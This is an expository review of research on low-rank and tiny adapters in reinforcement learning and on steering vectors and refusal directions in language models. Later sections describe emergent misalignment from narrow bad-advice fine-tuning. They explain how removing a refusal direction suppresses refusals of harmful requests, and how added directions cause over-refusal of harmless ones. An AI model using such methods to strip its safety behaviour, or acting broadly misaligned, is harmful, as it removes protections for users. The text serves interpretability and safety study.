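Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, within noise. The company then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection, and the learning curves for full training and for adapters of different ranks were nearly identical. With both full training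 and adapters, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to backtrack and check its own work.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity. Performance also depended on which matrices the adapter was applied to. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although the two had about the same number of parameters.

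*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B on the harder DeepMath problems. Rank 1, with 2.7 million trained parameters, reached 79.3% accuracy, equaling rank 4 and beating every higher rank. Accuracy fell to 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. The collapse comes from unstable training under one fixed recipe, not from a lack of capacity, since a rank-128 adapter can represent everything a rank-1 adapter can. Changing the batch size changed the rank at which the collapse began. The sweep used a single random seed, and Thinking Machines, who tuned the learning rate for each rank, reported no such collapse.

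The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA also matched or slightly outperformed full training outside mathematics, when researchers trained the older LLaMA-7B on human feedback.

### How much a reward can teach

Thinking Machines expected rank 1 to be enough for reinforcement learning because a reward carries so little information. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of an example answer typically carries about one bit that the model could not have predicted, so an answer of 1,000 tokens carries about 1,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, so it learns what the trainer wants only from being told whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit.

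The argument can be made precise for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After each attempt, the weight update is a product $G = S\cdot \mathrm{Adv}$. The vector $S$ is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. The advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ measures how much better the attempt's reward was than the average. What the trainer rewards, $R$, enters only through the advantage, so

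$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}).$$

The update can therefore carry no more information about $R$ than the entropy of the advantage, which is about one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

In the MATH experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of roughly 10,000 problems, so training supplied at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research suggests that networks can store about two bits per parameter. By that estimate, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter could store about 6 million bits.

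A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and the amount depends on how often the model succeeds. It carries 0.98 bits at a success rate of 42% and 0.19 bits at 3%, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Other algorithms could extract more from an attempt, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

### How TinyLoRA works

By this argument, even a rank-1 update is larger than necessary, but LoRA cannot use a lower rank. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this limit with TinyLoRA, which reuses directions the model already has.

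1. Break each frozen matrix $W$ into its strongest parts. A singular value decomposition writes $W$ as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which reads one input direction, multiplies by a strength and writes to one output direction. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pieces, with their output directions in $U$, their strengths in $\Sigma$ and their input directions in $V$, and freezes all three.
2. Insert a 2 by 2 matrix $R$ between them. Its four entries determine how much more each input direction should feed into each output direction. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains these entries directly.
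3. Replace $R$ with a weighted sum of $u$ fixed random matrices $P_i$, and train only the weights $v_i$ of that sum.
4. Use the same $v_i$ for many of the model's matrices.

The result is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Bigr)V^{\top}.$$

Suppose the two strengths are 10 and 6, and the single random matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). If training sets $v_1$ to 0.1, the strengths become 11 and 6.48, and each input direction also feeds slightly into the other's output. Training cannot adjust these four changes separately, so setting $v_1$ to 0.2 would double them all.

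Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in all, so thirteen trained numbers amount to about one for every 15 matrices. Stored at 16 bits each, the thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes.

### What 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each problem several times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about four points. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

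Their explanation builds on the argument about information. An example answer doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so supervised training has to store the useful method along with all the incidental details of wording. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers consistently coincide with high reward, while the effects of irrelevant features average out.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy. With 100 trained parameters, the three-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60% and the Qwen model of the same size reached 74%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved.

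Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, in absolute terms, to come within 5% of the accuracy of full training. Aghajanyan and colleagues saw the same trend in intrinsic dimension. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion weights might be trainable for many tasks with a handful of numbers. The school mathematics is the same for every model, so the falling count must reflect what the larger models already contain.

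### Two starting points, and perhaps two models

Morris and colleagues give two different starting scores for the model on GSM8K, so the size of the gain is unclear. When they discuss GSM8K alone, the model starts at 76% and reaches 91%, a gain of 15 points. When they compare six benchmarks (GSM8K and five harder ones), it starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The different training problems in the two experiments cannot explain the discrepancy, because the starting scores were measured before training. The prompt or the grading may have differed, or the 76% may belong to the three-billion-weight version, whose starting score they also list as 76.0%.

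Training 13 numbers raises the average score on the six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. This is about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raises the average to 55.2.

That comparison also has a problem. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied reinforcement learning to base models, but they trained the Instruct version, which Qwen's developers had already tuned. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured both the base and Instruct versions without further training.

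| Qwen2.5-7B | Source of scores | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained | Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 | 64.0 | 40.6 |
| Listed as Instruct, untrained | Morris and colleagues | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| Instruct, untrained | Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7 | 75.4 | 51.4 |
| Instruct, 13 trained numbers | Morris and colleagues | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| Instruct, 196 trained numbers | Morris and colleagues | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
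| Full training | Morris and colleagues | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

MATH-500 consists of 500 test problems from MATH. The two studies probably graded answers differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, the listed starting scores look like those of the base model, and the scores after training 13 numbers look like those of the unmodified Instruct model. Most or all of the gain from 40.3 to 50.1 could therefore come from the difference between two versions of Qwen.

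The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also depends on the model's starting score. If the model started at 76%, supervised training of 13 numbers raised its score slightly, to 83%. If it started at 88% or 92%, the same training lowered it.

When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the Instruct model with TinyLoRA, its accuracy barely changed. With up to four trained numbers, GRPO moved its average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by less than a point, and with 16 numbers both scores rose by 0.1. Even an ordinary LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH-500. Their experiment is not an exact replication, because they shared the same numbers among all 196 matrices, set the learning rate by a formula instead of tuning it, and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. Still, their results make confidence in the 15-point figure hard to justify.

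### Searching a handful of numbers without gradients

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did improve. Kulkarni and colleagues trained it both with GRPO and with Bayesian optimization, a way to find good settings of a few numbers when each test is slow and noisy. Without computing any gradients, their program tests one setting on 256 training problems, fits a statistical model of how accuracy depends on the numbers, and uses that model to pick the next setting.

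The table shows the points gained on MATH-500, where the untrained base model scored 43.5%.

| Trained numbers | Bayesian optimization | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 15.8 | 16.9 |

A LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters gained 28.5 points. So tuning a few numbers gives a real part of the improvement in this model, though much less than training a full-sized adapter does. When tuning two numbers, GRPO did much worse than the search over the same settings. A count based on gradient training can therefore overstate how many numbers a gain requires, because the optimizer may miss a good setting.

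### Elicitation or teaching

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, fewer than the roughly 332 needed to store ten ten-digit telephone numbers. That is too few to encode a detailed method for solving word problems, and the random matrices contain nothing about mathematics. The method must already be in the model's billions of frozen weights, and training the 13 numbers elicits it. Teaching a model many unrelated facts, by contrast, would take an update that grows with the number of facts.

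A rank-1 LoRA adapter, by contrast, can store far more than 208 bits, so its success in reinforcement learning is consistent with the training having taught the model a good deal.

It is less clear what TinyLoRA elicits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge and only its style has to change, particularly toward longer answers, which are known to help with mathematics. In their runs, larger updates tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards. But longer answers can't explain all of the gains, because Kulkarni and colleagues saw gains even with answers limited to 1,024 tokens.

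A large part of those gains probably comes from the model answering more consistently. The untrained model scores 43.5% on MATH-500 and 64.9% on GSM8K when its answers are sampled at random according to its probabilities, but 64.0% and 88.0% when it always picks the most likely next token. Training four numbers specifically to improve accuracy when the model always picks that token added only 2.4 points on MATH-500 and slightly lowered the score on GSM8K. Much of the gain under random sampling could therefore come from making likely tokens even likelier. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, has a similar effect.

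A small update can have an even simpler effect, producing a large and useful improvement on mathematics problems while teaching the model hardly any mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, scored 41.5% on GSM8K when it always picked the most likely token. Bayesian optimization of two numbers raised this by 27.3 points. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself in a loop, which had spoiled a large share of its answers. The search passed GRPO's final score after trying only nine settings besides the unchanged model.

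Qwen may also have seen problems like the test problems during pretraining, as Morris and colleagues note. Thinking Machines used Llama for their main comparison because Qwen's pretraining data was chosen partly to improve mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what a model learns during reinforcement learning. The differences between model families fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, GRPO with up to four TinyLoRA numbers changed accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points. But DeepSeek-Math-7B had plenty of mathematical pretraining and its accuracy under random sampling fell slightly, so such pretraining is evidently not sufficient. None of these experiments can separate familiarity with mathematics from exposure to the test problems.

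Llama and Mistral had weak results in the small random subspace even though their rewards carried enough information to train a larger adapter. At the start, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-7B solved only 1% to 3% of their training problems, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5-7B. In at least 90% of their groups of four attempts, all four got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. But rank-32 LoRA adapters, trained with the same recipe, raised the accuracy of Llama and Mistral on GSM8K by about 19 points with greedy decoding. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the small random subspace apparently contained no useful direction for these models.

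TinyLoRA also benefits from its frozen directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two input and two output directions contain 16,384 numbers, none of which are included in the count of 13. Anyone with the model can recompute them, so leaving them out is fair in one sense. But they are the directions along which each matrix acts most strongly, so a small coefficient can have a large effect. The projections used to measure intrinsic dimension are purely random, so TinyLoRA's counts are not comparable with those. Keeping more than two pairs of directions per matrix lowered accuracy, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs make the few trained numbers harder to optimize. An experiment with random frozen directions and the same number of trained coefficients would show how much the model's own directions contribute.

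### What reinforcement learning changes when every weight is free

LoRA and TinyLoRA restrict the update in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied unrestricted updates by comparing the weights of published models before and after full reinforcement learning, which they define to include methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning had changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights, compared with 85% to 94% for supervised fine-tuning.

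Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In the four models whose updates were analyzed for rank, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum possible.

This finding is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters because sparsity and rank are separate properties. A 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero, while a rank-1 matrix usually has no zero entries. In addition, Mukherjee and colleagues describe the update that unconstrained training produces, whereas the LoRA experiments test whether a much simpler update would be enough.

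Rounding may account for some of both findings. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller change can disappear when the weight is stored, and weights counted as unchanged may often have changed too little to register. Rounding can also raise an update's rank, since deleting the smallest entries of a rank-1 matrix generally produces a matrix of much higher rank. Rank also counts every direction equally, however small the update is in that direction, so a few directions could account for most of the update even when its rank is above 99%.

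Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The resulting models did as well as the originals or better, and every weight matched the original run to within 0.0001. The changed weights were therefore enough to reproduce the update, but identifying them required a complete training run first, as with lottery tickets.

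The masks partly agree between runs. When two runs differed only in their random seed, the overlap between the weights they changed works out to an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.43, compared with 0.22 for random sets of the same size. When the data and the algorithm differed too, the IoU was about 0.27, compared with 0.09 by chance. Some of this agreement could again come from rounding. Stored values lie closer together near zero, so the same small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, whatever the model is learning.

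The updates apparently stay sparse mainly because the training text is close to what the model already writes, not because of reinforcement learning itself. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers changed only 9% of its weights. Training models on preferred and rejected answers unlike the ones they would have written changed over 92% of the weights.

This suggests another explanation for the gap that Morris and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Their supervised training used answers from another source, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. If supervised training on the model's own correct answers also worked with 13 numbers, reinforcement learning's advantage would come from the familiar text rather than from the small amount of information in the reward.

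### Emergent misalignment from one rank-1 adapter

Supervised fine-tuning on text from another source can still produce a broad change with a small adapter. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice. A single rank-1 adapter on one MLP matrix in a middle layer was enough to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned. That matrix maps 13,824 neuron activations to the 5,120 entries of the residual stream, so the adapter has 18,944 trained numbers, or about one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

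The misalignment also appeared after full fine-tuning, so the restriction to low rank did not cause it. It occurred in three model families and in models with as few as half a billion weights.

Morris and colleagues' account of supervised learning suggests that a small adapter should struggle here, because the examples contain far more detail than it could store. Evidently the adapter can change the model's behavior without storing that detail. The examples contained bad advice on one subject, so they could not have taught the model the other kinds of misconduct it went on to show. As with school mathematics, a small update seems to have brought out something the model had already learned in pretraining.

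The adapted matrix writes directly to the residual stream, so for each token the adapter adds the same vector $b$, scaled by the neurons' activity. During training, the direction of $b$ turned sharply over a short stretch of steps, and Turner and colleagues linked this turn to a similarly abrupt change in behavior. Adding one direction at one layer is therefore enough to make this model broadly misaligned. A model misaligned by full fine-tuning could still rely on other directions as well.

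## Steering: how many activation directions control a behavior

A rank-1 misalignment adapter adds multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In steering, researchers add such a vector directly. This gives another way to count the degrees of freedom that carry a behavior, which is to find how many activation directions are needed to control it.

### Steering sentiment

Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative in tone, makes a harmless example. To find a direction for it, a researcher runs the model on a set of positive texts and a set of negative ones, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

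$$v = \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}.$$

Suppose the stream had only three entries, and the average activation was (3, 4, 4) for positive texts and (1, 3, 2) for negative ones. Then $v$ is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat v$. A text with activation $h$ has the sentiment coordinate $h\cdot\hat v$, which averages 6 over the positive texts and 3 over the negative ones.

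Now take a negative review with the activation (0, 5, 2), whose coordinate is also 3. Adding $v$ gives (2, 6, 4) and raises the coordinate to 6. If the later layers judge sentiment by this coordinate, they will now treat the review as positive. The other standard intervention projects the direction out,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

which gives (−2, 4, 0) and a coordinate of 0. Projection does this to every text, so the later layers can no longer tell positive from negative along this direction. Zero isn't a neutral value, though. The midpoint between the two averages is 4.5, so in this example projection also pushes every text toward the negative side. Neither intervention affects the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $v$, where the model might record the topic of the review.

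*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of real models and tasks. Removing it reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews by 76%. A model with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, would fall to about 60%. Nearly half of the loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, because the model had summarized the sentiment of the preceding words there. The model kept the other 24% of its above-chance accuracy, so it had another way to judge sentiment.

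### What a count of one leaves out

A one-dimensional result means that changing one coordinate of the residual stream is enough to turn the behavior up or down. The count leaves out the thousands of entries in the vector, the layers that compute the coordinate, and the layers that act on it. One direction also doesn't correspond to a small number of weights, because preventing the model from ever writing to it would take a rank-1 change to every matrix that writes to the stream.

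Even when the count is one, many different vectors can work. Suppose a later layer in the sentiment example responds only to the sum $2h_1+h_2+2h_3$. Adding (2, 1, 2) raises this sum by 9, but so does adding (4.5, 0, 0) or (0, 9, 0). The last two are perpendicular to each other, yet they have the same effect on the later layer. They have to be longer than (2, 1, 2) to produce that effect, with lengths of 4.5 and 9 instead of 3.

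Several perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect even if the later layers respond only to one direction $w$. A vector at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as long as one along $w$ to have the same effect. For any set of mutually perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines with $w$ add up to at most 1. So if no vector may be more than $c$ times as long as the one along $w$, at most $c^2$ perpendicular vectors can work. For example, a limit of three times the length allows at most nine. Finding several perpendicular steering vectors with the same effect is therefore weak evidence for several mechanisms.

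Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that tests of the output cannot determine which of several equivalent vectors a model uses. For small steering strengths $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ changes the scores of the possible next tokens by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the stream. If $Ju=0$ for some vector $u$, then $v$ and $v+u$ have the same effect.

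Their experiments support this only partly. They steered two models on five traits, including sentiment and politeness, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changed the results. This is a weak test, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect. The matrix $J$ also varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. They then compared the difference of means with the main direction of variation in the same data. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite), yet their effects differed little, which would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

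### How reliably one vector works

Sentiment is easier to steer than many other behaviors. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that many behaviors barely respond to steering, and that for many of the datasets tested, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior or attitude, and measured how much the steering vector raised the score of the answer matching that behavior or attitude relative to the other answer. The average effect was positive, but the vector made the matching answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across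 the sets.

Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering worked. The first was whether the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions. If these differences are scattered, their average describes few of them. The second was whether the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the steering vector. In a longer analysis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

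The steering vector also depended on the prompt format. Braun and colleagues computed a vector from each of seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behavior, the vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, since vectors from repeated large samples in one format had similarities above 0.99. Vectors from different formats still worked about equally well, and on largely the same behaviors. Whether one direction can control a behavior therefore seems to depend mostly on the behavior, at least in this one older model and with multiple-choice questions.

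### One refusal direction or many

Researchers have argued most about how many directions control refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. The models mostly kept their general abilities after the removal, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

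Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger rather than refusal, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in more than whether the model refuses them. In the Llama-2 models, removing the direction was much less effective at preventing refusals when the prompt included the developer's standard instructions, which suggests that the direction did not account for all of the refusal in that setting.

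Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization instead of subtracting averages to search for other directions that controlled refusal with as few side effects as possible. Their best single directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference of means did, so the difference of means had apparently captured something besides refusal.

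They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. These regions were cones, which consist of all the combinations

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. In two dimensions, such a cone is a quarter of a plane. Negative coefficients are excluded because they could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

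Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. As the dimension of the cone grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and in the Qwen2.5 family this happened sooner in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream can hold more distinct directions. The stream has 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they compared and 5,120 in the largest.

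Every direction in an ideal cone controls refusal on its own, so even with a five-dimensional cone, someone needs to adjust only one number. The five dimensions describe the set of directions to choose from. This is compatible with what Arditi and colleagues found, but not with the idea that their direction is the only one.

The cones could exist even if the later layers responded to only one direction, $w$. By the length argument above, five perpendicular vectors could each produce refusal when added if they were about 2.2 times as long as the best one. Removal is a stricter test, because a projection doesn't depend on the vector's length. If the refusal signal lay entirely along $w$, removing a direction with a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$ to $w$ would weaken the signal by only a fifth. The cones' success under removal is therefore better evidence than their success under addition that refusal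 involves more than one direction.

### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

Changing the coordinate along one direction leaves the coordinate along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer. Later layers can mix the two, so removing one direction can weaken the other. Let $p$ and $q$ be coordinates along perpendicular directions, and suppose the next layer replaces $q$ with $q+2p$. If both start at 1, $q$ becomes 3. Removing the first direction beforehand sets $p$ to 0, so $q$ stays at 1.

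Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and removing either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

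A search with this criterion still found several refusal directions. Removing any one of them suppressed refusal more than removing a random direction did, though the effect shrank with each additional direction found. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together increased the effect, and removing four or more suppressed refusal more than removing the difference of means did. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce this gain.

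This is stronger evidence than the cones that refusal has more than one contributor. But the search optimized every direction toward the same example answers, which the researchers had produced using the original refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Why adding and removing can give different counts

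Adding three fixed vectors to the residual stream is the same as adding a single vector, their sum. So if any fixed shift produces a behavior, one direction is enough to produce it. Removing a behavior may require several directions, because different inputs may depend on different ones.

In a hypothetical model, unsafe requests have coordinates $(p,q)=(2,0)$, impossible ones have $(0,2)$ and ordinary ones have $(0,0)$. The model might refuse when $p+q$ is at least 1, or when either coordinate alone is at least 1. Under both rules, adding $(1,0)$ makes the model refuse everything, and removing the $p$ direction changes its response only to unsafe requests.

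Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) distinguishes the two rules. It turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), whose sum is 0, so a model that uses the sum complies. A model that checks each coordinate still refuses, because $p$ is still 1. Impossible requests behave the same way, with the coordinates swapped. Removing one direction therefore eliminates all refusals under the sum rule, while the per-coordinate rule requires removing two.

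Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, ran both kinds of test on 11 types of refusal. These included refusals of unsafe requests, such as requests for hate speech, as well as refusals of incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a human. The researchers computed a direction for each type in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights.

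In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. These similarities may overstate what the refusal types have in common, because all but one of the directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts, which gives them a shared component. If two refusal averages and the harmless average were equally far from a common center, in perpendicular directions, the two resulting refusal directions would have a similarity of 0.5.

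Joad and colleagues found that adding each vector had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, even though the vectors point in different directions. As the strength increased, the models refused more of the requests they should refuse and more of the harmless ones. At the final setting, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds with every vector. Rates that high leave little room for differences, so the similar trade-off at lower strengths is more informative. An exception was the vector for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left refusal rates at about 50%, the level the test set was built to give without steering.

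The vectors did change how the models refused. The vector for questions that treat the model as human produced answers stressing that it is not a person, and the vector for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. A yes-or-no refusal score misses this variation, so the count of one direction applies only to whether the model refuses.

Joad and colleagues found further components of refusal when they removed the safety direction. The models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types suppressed refusal much more broadly. The sum rule predicts this pattern, in which different kinds of requests contribute to one shared signal. A dictionary analysis by the same researchers also suggests a shared core.

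Their removal results are somewhat inconsistent, however. They report that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the safety direction, but in a second comparison, on harmful prompts from a common test pool, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. Removing the mixed direction reversed 70% to 87%. The difference between the mixed direction and the others is large enough to take seriously, but the size of the remaining components is uncertain.

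Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, combine the two tests in one definition. They call a behavior $t$-dimensionally steerable if, both when adding directions and when removing them, control improves or holds steady as the number of directions grows to $t$, then levels off. Only coherent responses count as successes. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

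By this definition, refusals from safety training were one-dimensional, although several distinct directions each worked about equally well. This is consistent with both the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found and the existence of alternatives to it. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when the prompt tells the model to decline everything.

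The contrast may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues found the directions. For safety refusals, they compared harmful with harmless prompts, while for general refusals they compared refusing with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. When the prompt contains an instruction to refuse, suppressing the refusal also means making the model disobey that instruction, which may involve more than refusal. Larger subspaces also sometimes made Qwen's answers incoherent, so it is hard to tell whether more directions would have helped.

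Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous may also be more complex than refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more directions to account for 80% of the variance in their activations. But much of that variance may have no effect on whether the model refuses.

### How training shapes the count

Safety refusals may be concentrated in one direction partly because models learn to begin them the same way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to the training signal from the first token of each refusal. When many training examples open with the same words, they push the activations in similar directions.

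Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, which are the strengths of its independent directions, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

A matrix with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. If all four strengths were equal, the stable rank would be 4. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, training on refusals with more varied openings could raise the stable rank of the changes in activations and make refusal harder to remove with a single direction. The experiments used only one small model, but they suggest that a single direction can control refusal partly because of how developers write refusals, and that developers could change this.

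### General and narrow misalignment

The rank-1 adapter showed that one direction is enough to make a model broadly misaligned, but not that different harmful datasets lead to the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets do converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which the researchers could use to control misaligned behavior.

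The model could fit the training examples by learning only to give bad medical advice, without becoming misaligned in general. Soligo and colleagues found a linear representation of this narrow solution too, but they had to add a penalty on KL divergence to make a model learn it. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities move from a reference, usually the original model's.

The general solution reaches a lower loss, so it fits even the narrow examples more efficiently, and it is more stable when the researchers perturb it. It also has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining, as one would expect if fine-tuning elicits it. Both solutions have linear representations, so counting dimensions can't explain why training favors the general one.

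Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how separate the two solutions are. The narrow bad advice survived Orgad and colleagues' pruning, which suggests that a separate narrow solution was available, but Nadaf's intervention eliminated that advice. The directions Nadaf blocked may have included part of the narrow solution, or training may have been unable to find that solution without an extra incentive.

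*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable emergent misalignment is. It found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately largely because answer lengths differed between the datasets. With lengths matched, the models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The study also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. A direction shared across one group's datasets might therefore depend on features those datasets have in common, such as the length and style of the answers.

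### The dimension of a cloud of activations

If a researcher runs a model on thousands of inputs and records one activation vector for each, the vectors form a cloud of points. The intrinsic dimension of that cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a point lies within it. Despite the similar name, this is different from the intrinsic dimension of training in random subspaces, because it involves no training and no target score.

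One common estimator compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$th power of its radius, so if the points are evenly spread at that scale,

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>x\right)=x^{-d},\qquad x\ge 1.$$

The median ratio of the two distances is therefore $2^{1/d}$. Along a line, the second neighbor is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is about 7% farther away, and in 37 dimensions about 2%.

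Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied this and related estimators to 28 models on multiple-choice questions and simple synthetic tasks. They used the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The estimated dimension was generally between 5 and 37, although the vectors had between 768 and 4,096 entries. In the outputs of the MLP layers, it tended to rise in the early layers, peak in the middle and then fall. The peak often came shortly before the layer at which the correct answer could be read from the activations. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a correlation and caution that the estimates are noisy.

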